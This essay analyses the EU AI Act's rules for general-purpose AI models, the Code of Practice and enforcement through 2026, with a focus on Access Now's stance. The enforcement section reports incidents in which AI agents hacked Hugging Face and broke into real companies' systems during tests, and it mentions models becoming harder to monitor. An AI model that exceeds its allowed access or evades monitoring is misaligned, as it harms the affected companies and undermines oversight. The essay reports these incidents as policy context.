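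In the European AI Fund's collection of reactions, *European Civil Society on the AI Act deal*, Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties said that only OpenAI's GPT-4 was known to exceed the threshold at the time, since Google had published no figure for Gemini. A provider can argue that its model is an exception to the presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold, for example because many businesses use it. The definition of systemic risk in Spain's draft listed risks to national security, public policy and public health, and the final Act adds fundamental rights.

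Under Article 56, the Commission's new AI Office encourages the drafting of codes of practice. A provider must show that it complies with Articles 53 and 55, either by following a code or in some other adequate way. The three governments thus got codes, but a provider that rejects them still has the legal duties.

France, Germany and Italy failed to keep tiers and binding rules out of the final deal, though they probably weakened the rules. Spain told member states that its November draft contained "only very limited obligations". That draft dropped the October plan for vetted outside testers from the duties for models with systemic risk, and the final Act does not require outside testing either.

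The developer of the model behind the hiring tool must now give the small firm documentation that helps the firm meet its duties as the provider of a high-risk system. Unless the model poses systemic risk, the Act does not require the developer to test it for bias against foreign names, so that testing remains the firm's responsibility.

The signatories of the October 2022 letter had wanted much more than this, with the full high-risk requirements applying to every GPAI provider. Article 53 gives downstream firms some of the information the signatories said those firms lacked, but it does not require most developers to look for or correct flaws in their training data. The deal comes much closer to meeting the joint demand of July 2023 for "a clear set of obligations", which was so vague that almost any binding rules would satisfy it.

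### Access Now's verdict

The week after the deal, Access Now published a long analysis, *Human rights protections…with exceptions*, which did not mention general-purpose AI or foundation models. Access Now attacked the exceptions to the bans, the weak protection of migrants and the high-risk filter, and warned that nobody could judge the deal properly until the legal text was public. It concluded that the Act "promises to protect police and private companies far more than people".

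Access Now complained that the risk-based approach had confined human rights protection to a limited number of uses. The rules for models are a partial exception, since the duties in Article 53 apply whatever a customer does with the model. These duties don't give affected people any rights of their own, so they fall well short of the rights-first law Access Now wanted in 2021. Still, an analysis of what the Act covered regardless of use should have discussed them.

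Leufer did comment on models elsewhere that month, in Parmy Olson's column *Small but welcome step in prying open AI's black box*. Olson welcomed the new duty to summarise training data but thought the wording vague enough for companies to hide a good deal. Leufer told her that campaigners had just been through "15 years of begging social media platforms for information" about their algorithms and did not want to repeat the experience. This is the only remark about models found from anyone at Access Now in those weeks. It shows that he supported transparency in general, but not whether he thought Article 53 was adequate.

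Parliament approved the Act on 13 March 2024. The same day, Access Now called it "a failure for human rights, a victory for industry and law enforcement" in *The EU AI Act* (2024). It listed five failings:

- The bans did not properly cover biometric mass surveillance or predictive policing.
- Article 6(3) let developers exempt themselves from the high-risk rules.
- Police and migration authorities escaped public transparency requirements.
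- The exemption for national security was too broad.
- Migrants had weaker protection than EU citizens.

None of the five items on the list is about GPAI models. Leufer added that the law was "littered with concessions to industry lobbying", which could include the rules for models, but the only industry concession on the list is the high-risk filter. Access Now's verdict therefore doesn't show whether it considered Articles 53 and 55 a failure or a success.

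Others saw merit in the deal. The law professor Philipp Hacker criticised its treatment of foundation models and open-source software, but in *Statement on the AI Act Trilogue Results* (2023) he called the agreement extremely important, partly because it showed that the EU could still be a major force in technology regulation. Enza Iannopollo, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told Reuters that businesses now had a solid framework for assessing and reducing risks. AlgorithmWatch shared many of Access Now's objections, but it credited civil society with winning impact assessments by deployers and a right to an explanation. It also welcomed lawmakers' decision not to leave large general-purpose systems to self-regulation.

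Several of those gains were goals that Access Now had helped to set in November 2021. It judged the Act mainly against Parliament's text of June 2023, and by that standard its disappointment over the bans was justified. Calling the Act a "failure" is harder to justify when it is compared with the Commission's original draft, which had fewer bans, required no impact assessments from deployers and placed no duties on the developers of general-purpose models.

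## 2024 to 2026: the Code of Practice and the start of enforcement

Articles 53 and 55 of the AI Act set out the duties of model developers only in broad terms. Article 55, for instance, does not specify which systemic risks a developer should look for or how. The Code of Practice supplied those details, which required settling several questions the legislators had left open.

### How the Code works

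Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code with input from more than 1,000 companies, academics, civil society groups and others, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). They led four working groups, invited comments on three drafts and delivered the final text on 10 July 2025.

The Code has three chapters. The transparency chapter contains a form where providers record the model information that Article 53 requires. The copyright chapter explains how to set up a policy for respecting copyright. The safety and security chapter applies only to models with systemic risk, and covers how providers should identify, test for and reduce risks, and report serious incidents.

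Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission and the member states' representatives on the AI Board have confirmed that the Code is adequate, and a provider that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following it. A provider that does not sign must find its own way to meet its legal duties and persuade the AI Office that this approach is adequate.

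France, Germany and Italy had also wanted codes in their 2023 non-paper, but with no sanctions at first and no firm duty beyond writing a model card. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine any provider that breaches the Act, whether or not it signed the Code. The Code is therefore not self-regulation, although companies still decide much for themselves. For each risk, a provider defines its own tiers of severity and decides which tier is unacceptable. Access Now objected to this kind of self-assessment in 2021, but the AI Office can now ask to see the assessment and challenge it.

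### The third draft and fundamental rights

The experts published the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) in March and asked for comments by the end of the month. Under the draft, signatories with the most capable models would have to assess four systemic risks: cyberattacks, help with making weapons of mass destruction, large-scale manipulation, and loss of human control over a model. Discrimination, invasion of privacy and child sexual abuse material were on a separate list of risks for "potential consideration".

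A provider would have to assess a risk from the optional list only if it was reasonably foreseeable and "specific to the high impact capabilities" of the model, meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a digital rights group with a European office, objected that this would leave out many risks to fundamental rights. For example, weaker language models can have the same bias as the hiring tool that scores applicants with foreign names lower, so a developer could conclude that the bias did not come from advanced capabilities and ignore it.

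CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) welcomed one improvement on the Act. The Act does not require outside testing, but the Code's drafters asked signatories to obtain an independent assessment before releasing a model with systemic risk. The assessors would only be required to examine risks the provider had identified, though. If the provider left out discrimination, the assessors would have no duty to point that out.

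The drafters argued that other laws, including the GDPR and the AI Act's own rules for high-risk systems, dealt better with risks to fundamental rights. CDT replied that these laws mostly regulate finished products and services. A firm selling a hiring tool, for example, has to manage only the risks it can reasonably reduce through the tool's design or the information it provides, which may not include bias in another company's model. The draft also required developers to document how they looked for bias, but not to share this with the firms that built on their models. CDT overstated the gap a little, since the firm can test its own tool, but the draft would have left the firm to find the problem on its own.

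The drafters had a stronger argument from the Act's definition of systemic risk, which begins with "a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The definition also mentions effects on fundamental rights, and a recital mentions discrimination, so legislators clearly expected some of these risks to qualify, though not necessarily all. In its best reply, CDT pointed to research that found larger language models could understand African American English better and yet be more prejudiced against it. Some discrimination therefore grows with a model's capabilities, and the drafters had no good reason to make all of it optional.

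The drafters also wanted to make compliance easy by building on safety frameworks that many companies already used. Sixteen organisations and individuals responded in a joint letter to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, available from CDT as *Civil society's urgent warning*. They wrote that only one of the company frameworks the drafters cited set out to meaningfully address human rights and child sexual abuse material, and that Meta's and Google's omitted bias and discrimination. The criticism was fair, because a code modelled on what companies already do will tend to omit whatever they have neglected.

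The signatories wanted the Code's main list to include fundamental rights, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made or shared without consent. They noted that several politicians who had negotiated the Act, including its rapporteur and a representative of the Spanish presidency, had sent Virkkunen a similar complaint on 25 March. The Ada Lovelace Institute, ARTICLE 19 and the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law signed the joint letter, but Access Now is not listed as a signatory.

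### The July text and the signatories

The experts changed the procedure in the final text. A provider must now list the risks that its model could pose to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, and then decide which are systemic, so it can no longer skip fundamental rights altogether. But only the four dangers on the old main list are compulsory in every case, and a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to high-impact capabilities. The developer of the model behind the hiring tool must consider discrimination, but may conclude that bias against foreign names is an ordinary flaw and go no further.

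Industry groups still thought the Code was too demanding. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, said on the day the Code was published that it "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice* that Marco Leto Barone of the Information Technology Industry Council asked for clear guidelines from the Commission and enough time to comply.

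Most of the leading Western developers signed anyway. EPR's *Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Other Tech Corporations Sign Code of Practice* names three of them, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral also committed to signing, according to *General-Purpose AI Code Of Practice (Working Groups 2, 3)*. Mistral did so even though its co-founding adviser had warned in 2023 that binding rules would effectively ban European language models. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, and its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

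The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025. WITNESS's *The EU GPAI Code of Practice* notes that developers have two more years to make models already on the market comply.

### Access Now's record on the Code

There is no known statement by Access Now on the Code from the period when the experts were drafting it, and no known record of whether Access Now took part. The process had more than 1,000 participants, so it could have contributed without announcing it.

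Access Now's collection of posts on the AI Act has nothing dated between July 2024 and December 2025, a gap that covers the entire drafting of the Code of Practice. Access Now was still following the Act, and in January 2025 it published a coalition statement on the Commission's guidelines for applying it. It also wrote about language models in *Artificial Insecurity*, a three-part series finished in February 2026 on the digital security problems of AI tools, such as the danger that a language model will expose confidential data.

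Access Now generally argues that AI rules should be "binding, enforceable, and rooted in human rights law". That principle is consistent with both attacking the Code as voluntary and defending it as a guide to binding duties, so it isn't evidence of what Access Now thought of the third draft.

### The campaign against reopening the Act

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments to the AI Act as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. Two weeks later Access Now marked the first year of the Commission's new term with a post accusing it of reversing course on human rights.

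In February 2026 Access Now published a joint letter asking legislators to keep Article 49(2). Under this article, providers that decide their system is not high-risk must still register it in a public database if its use is on the Act's list of high-risk uses. The signatories feared that without this check, providers could avoid the Act's main obligations. The demand followed from Access Now's long fight over the high-risk filter and concerned AI systems with particular uses, not GPAI models.

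The Omnibus had much less effect on models. The Commission proposed that the AI Office supervise systems, such as ChatGPT, that a company builds on its own GPAI model. But the duties in Articles 53 and 55 remained, and the power to enforce them took effect on schedule in August 2026. Access Now is not known to have commented on how the amendments affected GPAI.

The rules that Access Now cared about most were delayed. Deployers of high-risk systems will not have to carry out fundamental rights impact assessments until 2 December 2027, 16 months later than the Act originally required. In November 2026 the Commission was still asking for comments on a template for these assessments, according to the Future of Life Institute's newsletter (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*).

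### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to evaluate GPAI models, restrict access to them and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff.

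It already had an incident to look into. Days earlier, an OpenAI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. In September Google disclosed that a Gemini model had got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, and Anthropic had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reported that legal experts questioned how far the Commission's powers extended. One difficulty is that these incidents happened during testing, while the Act mainly regulates models that companies have put on the market.

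The Commission began by sending information requests about safety, security and copyright to more than 30 companies on 1 September, according to Mills (2026) in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine* dates the first questions to the end of August. By early October the Commission faced criticism in Brussels over the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, though Virkkunen promised to keep enforcing the rules.

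In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details on how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor. By late November the Commission was not known to have used its strongest powers, which are to fine companies and order models withdrawn.

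### Access Now in the autumn of 2026

At the end of August the Commission also designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (DSA), a separate law on online services. It was the first AI chatbot to come under that law, according to DW. The law firm Pinsent Masons says search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU are eligible for this designation.

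The designation covers ChatGPT's search functions but probably excludes much of its conversation with users. In The Next Web's example, the DSA should apply when a user asks for a list of local election candidates, but may not apply if the user goes on to discuss whom to vote for.

Daniel Leufer of Access Now saw the designation as a chance for the Commission to treat ChatGPT as a product and examine its design. That would help with features that encourage emotional dependence, for example, but it would do little for the small firm with the hiring tool. The DSA applies to the service OpenAI runs for the public, and the firm buys access to the underlying model.

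Leufer also made the closest thing to a known Access Now comment on the Code when he told Politico that the guidance for model developers was "more focused on so-called existential risks than risks to fundamental rights". The Next Web repeats the remark without naming the guidance, but it lists the same four dangers that must be considered under the Code, so Leufer was probably talking about the Code.

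His complaint about priorities is accurate, since a signatory must always assess the risk of cyberattacks but can decide that discrimination is not a systemic risk. But "so-called existential risks" poorly describes the four dangers. Hacking and manipulation do serious damage without threatening humanity's existence, and AI models had broken into real companies' systems that summer. Regulators have good reason to make developers test for both. They could also require tests for discrimination, as the signatories of the joint letter to Virkkunen had wanted.

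In October Access Now published a post by Giandana Gigena (2026), *Openness in AI development*, on projects that show how open AI can give people more control over the technology. The subject is relevant to the Act's partial exemption for most open-source models, on which Access Now has no known position. Openness can let firms that build on a model learn more about it than a closed developer would tell them, but publishing a model does not guarantee that anyone has checked it for bias.

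In November, The Future Society, Pour Demain and CeSIA, three groups that work on AI safety and governance, appealed to EU leaders to fully enforce the rules for advanced models. Two members of the European Parliament and several researchers joined them. They wanted the Commission to follow its information requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also wanted the EU to be able to verify what companies report about their own models, because the most demanding duties depend on those reports. Uuk does not name Access Now among the supporters, and there is no other evidence that it signed the appeal.
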